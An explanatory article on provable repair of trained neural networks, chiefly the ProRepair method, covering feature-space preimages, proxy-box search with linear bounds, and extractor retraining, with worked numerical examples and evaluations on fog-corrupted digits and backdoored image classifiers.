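# Repairing a neural network on individual inputs by moving their features into a verified region

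## What it means to repair a trained network on particular inputs

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it gives the right output on particular inputs it now gets wrong, while changing its behavior on other inputs as little as possible. The need usually arises after deployment, when a network that passed its tests turns out to fail on a handful of inputs.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a foggy image of a handwritten 7 that a digit classifier labels as a 5. A classifier that makes one such mistake tends to make others like it. The digit classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) set out to repair in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* labels 96.5% of clean test digits correctly, but only about 20% of foggy ones. The same paper also shows a photograph of a fox squirrel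 that an 18-layer image network labels as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

The owner of such a network could leave the fault alone, which may be sensible for a digit reader but not for a network that advises pilots. Retraining on the original data plus the corrected failures is slow, and the data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the failures alone, risks damaging what the network already does well. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method called ProRepair. It assumes that the owner can read and change every weight, has the failing inputs and knows what the output should have been, but does not assume any further training data.

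### Layers, features and the cut between extractor and head

A feed-forward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function. In this literature the function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

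*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy network with two inputs, two hidden units, two output scores and zero biases. On the input (3, 4), the hidden units compute ReLU(1·3 − 2·4) = 0 and ReLU(2·3 − 1·4) = 2. The first score is the first activation minus the second, and the second score is the reverse, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network predicts class 2.

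The engineer cuts the network in two at an intermediate layer of their choice. The layers up to the cut form the extractor, f_e, and the layers after it form the head, f_c, so f(x) = f_c(f_e(x)). An input's feature is the vector of activations it produces at the cut. In the toy network, with the cut after the hidden units, the feature of (3, 4) is (0, 2). Ma and colleagues leave only one activation layer in the head for small networks and two for larger ones, so the extractor does nearly all of the computation.

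Suppose the correct answer for (3, 4) was class 1. The head scores class 1 at least as high as class 2 exactly when the feature's first component is at least as large as its second. The repair therefore has to move the feature from (0, 2) to a point that meets this condition. Raising the extractor's −2 weight to 0 is enough. The feature becomes (3, 2) and the scores become 1 and −1, with no change to the head. ProRepair applies the same idea to networks with many thousands of weights. In those networks, the set of good features, called the feature-space preimage, has no such simple description, so ProRepair uses a proxy box, a small box of features that provably lies inside the preimage.

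The toy network also shows why repair is difficult, since a weight change that fixes one input can alter the answers for others. The same change flips the answer for (3, 5) from class 2 to class 1 and leaves the answer for (5, 4) at class 2. The flip corrects another error if (3, 5) is an instance of the original fault, but introduces a new error if class 2 was correct, and we can't determine which from the arithmetic alone.

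### Writing down what a correct output is

A repair algorithm needs the desired output in a form it can compute with. The standard form is an output property, a set of linear inequalities on the output, each of the form

c · f(x) + d ≥ 0,

where c is a vector of coefficients, one for each output, and d is a number. Take a classifier with three classes and an input whose correct class is the first. Two inequalities express that the first score is at least as high as each of the others:

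- f(x)₁ − f(x)₂ ≥ 0, with c = (1, −1, 0) and d = 0
- f(x)₁ − f(x)₃ ≥ 0, with c = (1, 0, −1) and d = 0

With n classes, each input has n − 1 inequalities that its output must satisfy. A violating input is one whose output breaks at least one of them. The repair set consists of the violating inputs that the owner tells the algorithm to correct.

These inequalities allow ties. Setting d to a small negative number can rule them out by requiring the correct class's score to exceed the others by a margin. The inequalities can also constrain outputs that aren't class scores. Tao and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with a single output that must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, which takes two inequalities with d = 0.1.

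One limit of this form is that all the inequalities must hold at once, so a property cannot allow alternatives. This was a problem for Sotoudeh and Thakur when they worked with ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turning advice to aircraft on a possible collision course, because one of its safety rules allows either of two pieces of advice. They instead required, at each point, whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. This is stricter than the rule, but any network that meets it also satisfies the rule.

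### Single points, whole regions, and proof

Point-wise repair corrects a finite list of inputs, while region-wise repair corrects all of the infinitely many inputs in a continuous region. Correcting only the foggy 7 is a point-wise task. Sotoudeh and Thakur make it region-wise by drawing a straight line from the clear image to the foggy one and requiring the right answer at every density of fog in between.

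Repair is provable if the method returns a network only when that network satisfies the stated property on all the specified inputs. The guarantee is modest for a finite list, since anyone can check it by running the repaired network on each input, but much stronger for a region, where no amount of sampling can prove that the property holds throughout. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formulates the region-wise task as deciding whether there exists a change to at most k weights such that the output is acceptable for all inputs in the region. The problem is hard because the "for all" is nested inside the "there exists". For a finite list, the "for all" reduces to a separate check on each input.

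Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, distinguish soundness from completeness. A repair method is sound if any network it returns is free of the known faults, and complete if it always finds a repair when one exists. Most provable methods guarantee only soundness, so they may fail to find a repair. For example, ProRepair's point-wise algorithm reports failure if it runs out of steps, which leaves the owner with the old network.

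### Four demands and two measurements

Sotoudeh and Thakur require four things of a repair, and Tao and colleagues require nearly the same four. A repair should correct the inputs in the repair set, preserve the network's behaviour on dissimilar inputs, generalise to similar faults outside the repair set, and be efficient enough to run on networks of practical size. Each requirement means little without the others. For example, a lookup table that stored the right answer for each listed input would fully meet the first two and take almost no computation, but it would not generalise, so the next foggy 7 would still be classified as a 5.

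The second and third demands have standard measures. Write f for the original network and f′ for the repaired one. Let S be a set of ordinary inputs outside the repair set, and G a set of inputs that resemble the repair set without overlapping it. Tao and colleagues then define

accuracy loss elsewhere = accuracy(f, S) − accuracy(f′, S)

repair generalization = accuracy(f′, G) − accuracy(f, G)

The first quantity, which they call drawdown, should be low, and the second should be high. For example, Ma and colleagues repaired a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 units, using 100 foggy digits as the repair set. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 96.29% to 94.54%, a loss of 1.75 points. Accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits rose from 23.20% to 81.93%, a generalization of 58.73 points.

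Ma and colleagues report the second measure, "generalization", as accuracy after repair (here 81.93%) rather than as the gain in accuracy, which matters when comparing papers. The two figures are close for fog but far apart for mild faults. When the corruption was a dotted line drawn across the digit, the same network was already right on 94.21% of the generalization set, and repair raised this to 94.67%. That accuracy is higher than the one for fog, but the gain was less than half a percentage point.

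Both measures depend on which sets the evaluator chooses. The choice is easy for fog because the public dataset MNIST-C contains foggy versions of the standard test digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not build a generalization set for their misclassified photographs because the images had no common fault to which a repair could generalize. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the second demand. A repair can change every score the network produces without lowering accuracy, as long as the highest score stays with the same class. Fu and Li set the stricter requirement that outputs on inputs away from the repaired region should not change at all.

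### Where in the network a correction can go

An engineer can correct a network in five places. Retraining and fine-tuning usually change all the weights. Several provable methods change only weights near the output, in the head, because the effect of such a change is easier to calculate. However, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *WARP* that the final layer of a text classifier with two to five classes has few weights to adjust, and these become too few as the repair set grows. ProRepair changes the extractor and leaves the head as it was. A fourth option is to keep the old weights and add a new module. Fu and Li attach a small patch network that is active almost only around the faulty input, and DeepCorrect, an earlier method that *PRUNE* (2025) describes, adds units that correct the outputs of the image filters most sensitive to distortion. Finally, a system can keep all the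 weights and replace the feature itself while the network runs. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) mention a method of this general kind in *WeightCode*, which stores each correction in a codebook attached to a layer.

People sometimes call both the third option and the last "editing features", but they work differently. ProRepair changes the weights that produce the feature, and the repaired network has the same shape as the original and needs no extra components. Run-time methods leave those weights unchanged and need the correcting device for as long as the network is in use.

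Researchers disagree about which end of the network to change. Ma and colleagues argue for changing the extractor, because a large change to the head shifts the regions of good features for every class, including classes that had no fault. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that, on their photographs, repairs to early layers could reduce accuracy far more than repairs to late ones, and they suggest concentrating on late layers. These views can both be right, because the methods differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved for new weights in a single layer, with no target for the features, while ProRepair adjusts the whole extractor by gradient descent towards a target that the unchanged head already handles correctly. The choice of target may matter more than whether the early layers change.

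### From minimal weight changes to feature regions

This account of provable repair starts with Goldberger and colleagues, who in 2020 looked for the smallest change to the weights that corrects a given list of inputs. In general this is a very hard optimization problem, so they changed only one layer, treated the unknown weight changes as the inputs of a new network, and used an existing verification tool to find them. The repairs came with guarantees, but the method was very slow. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it repaired only 3 points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days. Their own 2021 method separates the two roles of a weight, which helps determine both which units are active and what values they pass on. This turns the repair of one layer into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. However, the repaired network no longer has the original architecture.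 Fu and Li's patch networks, also from 2021, add to the architecture too. In 2023, Tao and colleagues introduced a method that preserves it.

Repair methods began to use feature space gradually. Fu and Li had already considered splitting a network and repairing the later part. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repaired large networks in a feature space with added modules, but it lost the guarantee because its approximation of that space was not sound. In 2025, ProRepair combined a verified region of features with changes to the extractor. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ProRepair, addresses unfair decisions. Hsu and colleagues have applied repair with guarantees to an inner layer of text Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

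*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons why industry had not adopted model-fixing methods: they distrusted the evaluations, and they feared damage to properties other than accuracy. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) took a different approach to repair in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the raw weights of 18 small flawed networks and a written statement of the rules the networks should follow. It repaired 16 of them, changing a median of three parameters in each. Fine-tuning repaired all 18 but changed nearly every parameter. Both sets of repairs were tested on about 420,000 cases, but neither was proved correct for the rest of the input range.

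## Finding a region of features that gives the right output

In the toy network, a single inequality described all the good features because its head is one linear layer. When the head contains ReLU units, the good features form a more complicated set.

Write s for the number of components in a feature and P for the set of outputs that satisfy the output property. The feature-space preimage is

f_c⁻¹(P) = {h ∈ ℝˢ : f_c(h) ∈ P},

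the set of all features that the head maps to an acceptable output. It depends only on the head and the property. A repair that leaves the head alone can therefore treat the preimage as a fixed target, and the input is correct as soon as its feature lies inside.

### Why the exact region is out of reach

If we fix a pattern of which ReLU units in the head are active and which output zero, the head becomes a linear function. The good features for that pattern then form a polytope, a region with flat faces. The whole preimage is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. Each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so a head with one layer of 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, give this growth as the reason exact computation does not scale.

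Complexity theory suggests that no method will avoid the problem in general. Deciding whether a region contains even one input that violates a property is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting all such inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. The paper's exact algorithm keeps halving the region until the inputs in each piece either all satisfy the property or all violate it. On a tiny network with two inputs, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violated the property, but it couldn't handle even moderately large networks. The hardness results are for the worst case, so a particular head may be easier, though an engineer can't count on that.

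### Approximating from inside or from outside

An under-approximation lies wholly inside the preimage, so every point in it gives the right output, but it may leave out other points that do. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage but may also include points that give a wrong output.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate both approximations with a small network that assigns positions on a 2×2 grid to four parking lots. The true region for lot 1 is the square with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Their under-approximation requires, among other constraints, that 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 ≥ 0. The position (0.5, 0.9) belongs to lot 1, but the left side is −0.105 there, so the under-approximation excludes it. The position (0.5, 1.1) lies outside lot 1 but satisfies all three inequalities of the over-approximation.

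Whether to over-approximate or under-approximate the region depends on its use. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, compute over-approximations because one of their tasks is to find every state from which a controlled vehicle would hit an obstacle, and missing one could cause a crash. Repair uses the region as a target, so it needs an under-approximation. With an over-approximation, training could move the feature exactly onto the target and the output could still be wrong. A final check of the network would catch the error, but the repair would still have failed.

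### Linear bounds on the head

To prove that a box of features lies inside the preimage, we must show that each inequality of the output property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box. For each inequality, linear bound propagation finds a linear function that is a lower bound, throughout the box, on the quantity that must be at least zero. Setting each feature to the end of its range that makes this function smaller gives the function's minimum over the box. If the minimum is at least zero, the whole box satisfies the inequality.

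The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so their bounds are exact, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out. The error comes from the activation functions. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit, and suppose that z stays between l and u for all features in the box. The unit always outputs 0 if u ≤ 0 and always outputs z if l ≥ 0. Both outputs are linear in z, so only a unit whose sum can take either sign, called an unstable unit, needs an approximation.

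Take an unstable unit with z between −1 and 3. ReLU(z) is 0 at the left end and 3 at the right end, and the straight line through these two points lies above the ReLU curve everywhere in between. A line through the origin with a slope k between 0 and 1 lies below the curve. This gives

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 3(z + 1)/4, with 0 ≤ k ≤ 1.

The upper line is exact at both ends and furthest off at z = 0, where it is 0.75 too high. With k = 0, the lower line is exact for negative z but 3 too low at z = 3. With k = 1, it is exact for positive z and only 1 too low at z = −1. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the widely used method CROWN as choosing k = 1 whenever u is at least |l|, which is the case here.

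The calculation then runs backwards through the head, starting from the quantity c · f_c(h) + d that must not be negative. It replaces each unstable unit by its lower line where the unit has a positive coefficient, and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds the unit and repeats this for the layer before, until only the feature h remains. The result has the form

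α · h + β ≤ c · f_c(h) + d for every h in the box,

where α is a vector with one coefficient for each feature component and β is a number.

The choice of k can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose we want to prove that 2·ReLU(z) − z is never negative, again with z between −1 and 3. This is true because the expression equals |z|. Replacing ReLU(z) by kz gives the lower bound (2k − 1)z. For k = 1 the bound is z, which falls to −1, and for k = 0 it is −z, which falls to −3, so neither proves the claim. For k = ½ the bound is 0 for every z, and the proof succeeds.

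Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, also point out that in a whole network, the line that fits one unit best doesn't necessarily give the best bound on the output. Recent verifiers therefore tune the slopes by gradient descent. Kern and colleagues extend this tuning to activation functions such as GELU and Swish, which large language models use in place of ReLU. Even with good slopes, the method is sound but incomplete. A bound of at least zero proves that the whole region gives the right output, but a negative bound doesn't show whether it does.

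### Covering the preimage with polytopes

PREMAP uses these bounds to build an under-approximation of a preimage within a bounded box that the user supplies. It calculates a linear lower bound for each inequality in the output property and keeps the points of the box where all the lower bounds are at least zero. Those points form a polytope inside the preimage.

A single polytope usually misses much of the preimage because bounds over a large box are loose, so PREMAP splits the box and calculates new bounds for each part. It can split along an input dimension, which works well when the input has few dimensions, or at the point where an unstable ReLU unit switches between its two states. Splitting at the switch makes the unit linear on each side, which removes its approximation error. PREMAP always splits the part where the polytope misses the largest volume of the preimage, which it estimates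 from random samples. It uses the samples only to choose what to split next, so every polytope is still proven correct. The user can stop at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced the method. The 2025 version reaches the same precision in about half the time because it chooses better input dimensions to split. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP. After each split, PREMAP2 tightens the bounds on earlier layers as well as later ones. It also prioritizes splitting units with loose approximations, and it measures looseness partly by the gap at z = 0, which was 0.75 in the example above. PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks, and it finished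 three times as many of the non-trivial image problems within the ten-minute limit. Those image problems were still small, since only a patch of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels could vary in a 32×32 image.

Ma and colleagues considered tools of this kind for ProRepair and found two obstacles. The tools need a bounded box to start from, but feature space is unbounded. An engineer could start from a very large box, but widening the box makes more units unstable and loosens the bounds. Kotha and colleagues describe ordinary bounds as almost vacuous when the only restriction on the input is that it be valid.

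The other obstacle is the shape of the resulting region. Moving a feature towards a region requires finding the nearest point in it, and finding it again after every training step. For a polytope, this means solving an optimization problem with a constraint for each face, whereas for a box it only means clipping each component to its allowed range. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, for example, a component of 0.2 becomes 0.4.

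Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, do produce boxes, but they use sampling instead of proof. Their method, RF-ProVe, uses decision trees to propose boxes and tests each one on random points. If all n = ln δ / ln R points give the right output, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box does too. For example, 688 correct points give 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the box is correct. Such a box might serve as a repair target, since point-wise repair checks the final output anyway. However, RF-ProVe also needs a bounded region to sample from, and a failed test does not show which way to move the box, whereas the signs of a linear bound's coefficients do.

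### Searching for a proxy box

Ma and colleagues argue that a repair needs only one proxy box close to the current feature, not the whole preimage. A box with center h and radius r contains every feature whose components each differ from those of h by at most r.

Ideally, each step of the search would find the point in the current box that breaks the inequalities by the smallest total amount. This point is hard to calculate exactly because the head is not linear and an inequality can hold in one part of the box and fail in another. ProRepair simplifies the problem by replacing the head with its linear lower bounds and treating any inequality it can't prove for the whole box as broken everywhere in the box. The problem is then linear, so its solution is always a corner of the box.

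The search runs as follows:

1. Place a box of radius r around the violating input's current feature.
2. For each inequality, calculate a linear lower bound α · h + β over the box, and then the minimum of that bound. The minimum is the bound's value at the center minus r times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in α.
3. If every minimum is at least zero, stop. The current box is the proxy box, and its center becomes the target for the feature.
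4. Otherwise, drop the inequalities whose minimum is already at least zero, and add up the coefficient vectors of the rest.
5. Move the center to the corner of the box where this sum favors the inequalities most. Each component rises by r if its summed coefficient is positive and falls by r if it is negative.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new box, and report failure if the search reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

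The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of layers in the head and the cube of their width. Each input's search is independent of the others, so the searches can run in parallel.

### A worked example

For example, a head could return its two feature components as its scores, y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂. The property is y₁ ≥ y₂, the violating input's feature is (0.2, 0.6), and the radius is 0.1. The head is linear, so the lower bound h₁ − h₂ is exact, with α = (1, −1) and β = 0. Its minimum over a box is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 below its value at the center. Each shift raises h₁ by 0.1 and lowers h₂ by 0.1.

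| Center of the box | y₁ − y₂ at the center | Minimum over the box | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | −0.4 | −0.6 | shift |
| (0.3, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.4 | shift |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | −0.2 | shift |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0 | stop |

The proxy box contains every feature with h₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Its worst corner is (0.4, 0.4), where the scores tie, which the property allows. One step earlier, the center was at (0.4, 0.4) and already satisfied the property, but half of the box around it did not. The search therefore continued past the boundary until the whole box satisfied the property.

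A third class shows why the search drops satisfied inequalities. Suppose the head also returns y₃ = 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 1, and the property also requires y₁ ≥ y₃. The difference y₁ − y₃ = 1 − 2h₁ + 2h₂ has a minimum of 1.4 over the first box, so the inequality already holds there. If the search added this difference's coefficients, (−2, 2), to (1, −1), the sum would be (−1, 1), and the center would move the wrong way, to (0.1, 0.7). Because the search leaves them out, the center moves exactly as in the table. The inequality still holds over the box centered at (0.5, 0.3), where the minimum difference is 0.2.

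### A box compared with a single point

A simpler method would search for one good feature by gradient descent on the total violation. In the worked example, the search would stop at about (0.4, 0.4), where the violation and its gradient both reach zero.

Ma and colleagues compared the two methods in 21 settings. In nine, they repaired digit classifiers that failed on fog, brightness or stripes. In the other twelve, they repaired image networks with backdoors, which an attacker had trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high with both methods, as expected, since neither changes the head. The box gave better repair generalization in every setting.

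They give two reasons for the difference. The box search uses the head's behavior over a whole neighborhood, so it is less likely to stall at a point where the gradient is close to zero. It also returns a target with safe features all around it, so a similar faulty input whose feature lands slightly off target can still get the right answer. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, because the two methods differ in both how they search and where they stop. Testing a gradient search that had to clear the boundary by a fixed margin would help show how much of the benefit comes from the margin alone.

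### Choosing the radius

The radius determines how far the center moves in each step and how deep inside the preimage the target ends up. It also affects how loose the bounds are. In the worked example, a radius of 0.01 needs 21 shifts and ends at (0.41, 0.39), barely across the boundary. A radius of 0.5 needs only two shifts but ends at (1.2, −0.4), which is more than three times as far from the original feature as (0.5, 0.3) is. If the cut comes after a ReLU layer, the extractor cannot produce (1.2, −0.4), because its activations are never negative. The published algorithm has no step that keeps the center within the range of features the extractor can produce.

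Ma and colleagues tested radii from 0.01 to 2.0 on backdoor repairs of two types of image network, with three datasets. Repair generalization improved as the radius grew from 0.01, was stable at moderate radii, and declined slightly at 2.0. They suggest that the search can't escape a local minimum when the box is small, and that a large box makes the linear bounds less accurate. They used a radius of 0.5 for backdoor repairs, where the networks are larger, and 0.1 for everything else.

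These values may not suit other networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases of the extractor's last layer by ten and dividing the weights of the head's first layer by ten doesn't change any output. But it makes the features ten times as large, so a radius of 0.1 covers only a tenth as much of their range. An engineer repairing a new network should therefore choose the radius relative to the typical size of its activations.

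### How the search can fail

The simplest failure occurs when no box of the chosen radius fits inside the preimage, or the search can't reach one that does. Suppose the head's single output equals its single feature component, and the property requires the output to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, only a box centered on 0 fits. From a feature of 0.35, the center moves to 0.25, 0.15 and then 0.05, where the box extends to 0.15, which is too high. The next shift moves the center to −0.05, where the box extends to −0.15, which is too low. The search then alternates between these two centers until it runs out of rounds. A radius of 0.05 would have succeeded with a center of 0.05.

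Several unproved inequalities can also require shifting the center in opposite directions. The search adds up their coefficients, which can cancel and leave the center where it is, even if a good box lies nearby. The search also doesn't guarantee that the box it finds is the nearest one, because each shift moves every component with a non-zero coefficient by the full radius, however little that component matters.

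Loose bounds cause a different kind of failure, in which the box lies inside the preimage but the verifier can't prove it, as happened with the function |z|. The risk grows with the size of the box and the number of activation layers in the head, which is an argument for Ma and colleagues' choice of a head with only one or two. The risk is much greater when the verifier has to bound the whole network, as in region-wise repair.

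The point-wise repair algorithm stops and reports failure as soon as it cannot find a proxy box for an input in the repair set. Ma and colleagues' main backdoor tests covered 24 combinations of dataset, attack and network, with 50 violating inputs in each. Every repair succeeded, so all 1,200 searches must have found a box.

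## Moving the features into the region by updating the extractor

The search gives each violating input a target, the center of its proxy box. The network still gets the input wrong because the input's feature has not moved. ProRepair then changes the extractor's weights until every input in the repair set produces a correct output.

### Why the head stays frozen

Freezing the head keeps the preimage fixed, so each proxy box remains valid however much the extractor changes, and ProRepair needs to find it only once. If training also changed the head, any update could invalidate the proof behind a box, and the engineer would have to search for a new box.

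Ma and colleagues also argue that a large change to the head can reduce accuracy, because it moves the boundaries between classes for every input. In the worked example, where the violating input has the feature (0.2, 0.6), an engineer could correct the output by adding 0.5 to the first score. But this expands the region for class 1 from h₁ ≥ h₂ to h₁ + 0.5 ≥ h₂, so every class-2 input whose h₂ exceeds h₁ by less than 0.5 is misclassified.

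A comparison of two repairs of a network with a backdoor motivates ProRepair. The first repair uses APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, to edit the head, and accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by about 40%. The second edits the extractor, and accuracy falls by 1.5%. Plots made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, show that after the extractor repair the features of the backdoored images lie in the clusters of their correct classes. The clusters also change position, but only because t-SNE computes a new layout for each plot.

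They don't name the network or the dataset. Freezing the head tends to preserve more accuracy, but not always. In one of their tests, on an 18-layer image network with ten classes, APRNN lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and ProRepair lowered it by 3.1, although ProRepair corrected far more of the backdoored images outside the repair set.

A further reason to change the extractor is that two inputs with the same feature get the same output from any head. If a backdoor pattern gives a stop sign the same feature as a yield sign, no change to the head can separate them, but a change to the extractor can, because it works from the pixels, where the two images still differ.

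### The repair loop

Write xᵢ for the i-th of n violating inputs and tᵢ for its target. ProRepair trains the extractor to reduce the mean distance between features and targets,

loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖f_e(xᵢ) − tᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector.

ProRepair starts each round by running the current network on all n inputs. If every output satisfies its property, it returns the network. If not, it calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to the extractor's weights, then updates those weights with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The targets stay fixed throughout. If ProRepair reaches the maximum number of rounds without success, it reports failure.

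The published algorithm checks the network at the start of each round, so it never tests the result of the last update. It would report failure even if that update had completed the repair. Adding one more check after the loop avoids this.

The loss uses the unsquared distance, so each feature is pulled toward its target center with the same strength at any distance. The average still includes inputs that already produce the right output, so their features keep moving toward the centers until the last input succeeds. In a repair set of 50, how far the features of the other 49 inputs move therefore depends on the slowest input.

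The loop can also fail when an easy repair exists. Changing one weight by hand, from −2 to 0, repairs the toy network from the start of this account, but the loop would not repair it. The input (3, 4) has the feature (0, 2), and the output is correct once the first component is at least as large as the second. With a radius of 0.1, the box search would set the target at (1.1, 0.9). But the first hidden unit receives a weighted sum of −5, where ReLU is flat, so small changes to the unit's weights don't change its output. The gradient for those weights is zero, and Adam doesn't update them. The second unit's activation falls from 2 to its target of 0.9 and stops. The feature is now (0, 0.9), which still gives the wrong class, and the loop runs out of rounds.

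A wide network has many other components that can move instead, which may be why every repair in the main backdoor tests succeeded. But nothing in ProRepair guarantees that gradient descent will reach the targets. ProF, a method by Ma and colleagues for repairing unfair decisions, also trains the extractor first. Because a fixed number of gradient steps can't guarantee success, ProF then uses a solver to change the last layer, a step ProRepair doesn't have.

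### A bound on the distance to the center

The box search yields a proof about the whole box, but the loss measures distance only to the box's center. A theorem by Ma and colleagues connects the proof to the loss.

Take one violating input. Let h be its current feature, with s components, and let t be the center of its proxy box, which has radius r. Let q be the point of the box nearest to h. Write L_center for the distance from h to t, and L_box for the distance from h to q. Then

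max(‖q − t‖, L_box) ≤ L_center ≤ L_box + r√s,

and if L_center ≤ r, the network's output on this input satisfies the property.

The proof has four steps:

1. To find q, clip each component of h to the range the box allows. Clipping leaves a component alone if it is within r of the center, and otherwise moves it to exactly r away. No component of q is therefore further from the center than the same component of h, so ‖q − t‖ ≤ L_center.
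2. The center is itself a point of the box. Since q is the nearest point of the box to h, L_box ≤ L_center.
3. A route from h to t by way of q is at least as long as the direct one, so L_center ≤ L_box + ‖q − t‖. Each of the s components of q − t has size at most r, so its length is at most √(s·r²) = r√s. This gives the upper bound.
4. A vector is at least as long as its largest component. If L_center ≤ r, every component of h is therefore within r of the center, which puts h inside the box. The box lies inside the preimage, so the output is correct.

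The published theorem covers a family of distance measures, with r√s replaced by r·s^(1/p), but ProRepair uses only the Euclidean case, p = 2.

In the worked example, the feature starts at (0.2, 0.6) and the search returned a box of radius 0.1 centered at (0.5, 0.3). The distance to the center is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424. The nearest point of the box is its corner (0.4, 0.4), which is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 away. Adding the radius term r√s = 0.1 × √2 = 0.141 gives an upper bound of 0.424, which equals the true distance because the feature, the corner and the center lie on one straight line. The bound is looser from most other starting points. For example, a feature at (0.2, 0.3) is 0.3 from the center and 0.2 from the box, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.141 = 0.341.

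The radius term r√s grows with the number of components s. For a layer of 100 units and a radius of 0.1, it equals 1, so a feature at a corner of the box is ten times as far from the center as the theorem's condition, L_center ≤ r, allows. If all 100 components are off by the same amount, the condition requires each to be within 0.01 of its target, while the box allows 0.1.

### Why the loss doesn't use the distance to the box

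Ma and colleagues reject the distance to the box as a loss, even though any point in the box is good enough, because the distance and its gradient shrink as the feature approaches the surface. Training can therefore stall before the feature gets inside.

This description fits the squared distance exactly, because its gradient shrinks as the two points approach each other. *Projected Gradient Descent*, a set of notes for the optimization course CPSC 406, gives the gradient of half the squared distance as the difference between the points. Suppose, for simplicity, that we could move the feature directly and that each step covered half the remaining distance.

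| Step | Aiming for the box | Scores correct? | Aiming for the center | Scores correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.6) | no | (0.2, 0.6) | no |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.5) | no | (0.35, 0.45) | no |
| 2 | (0.35, 0.45) | no | (0.425, 0.375) | yes |
| 3 | (0.375, 0.425) | no | | |

The feature moving toward the box approaches the corner (0.4, 0.4) but never reaches it. Its second component stays larger than its first, so the output is never correct. The feature moving toward the center crosses the surface at the second step, before it reaches the center.

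ProRepair uses the plain distance rather than the squared one. The gradient of the plain distance to the box would have length 1 everywhere outside the box, so it would not shrink as the feature approached, but it would drop to zero once the feature was inside. When the extractor has many inputs to correct, an update made for one input could then push another's feature back out through the surface. With the center as the target, the pull continues inside the box. The loss for an input also can't fall below r while its feature is outside, since at least one component of q is then exactly r from the center. The center is a sound target for either form of distance, but the stalling argument fully explains the choice only for the squared one.

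### What the point-wise guarantee covers

A distance of at most r is sufficient for a correct output but not necessary. In the table, the feature (0.425, 0.375) is 0.106 from the center, just over the radius of 0.1. It fails the theorem's condition, but it is still inside the box and the output is correct.

The loop checks only the outputs and stops as soon as they are all correct, so a feature doesn't have to enter the box. Features rarely move in a straight line, because every update changes weights that all the inputs share. If the feature in the example reached (0.35, 0.3), the first score would be higher and the loop could stop, even though the feature would still be 0.05 outside the box.

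The guarantee therefore comes from running the repaired network on each listed input, not from the theorem, and it would hold even if the targets were guesses. A faulty box could make a repair fail, but ProRepair still would not return a network that breaks the property on a listed input. The verified box provides a target that is certain to work if the feature reaches it, with a margin on every side.

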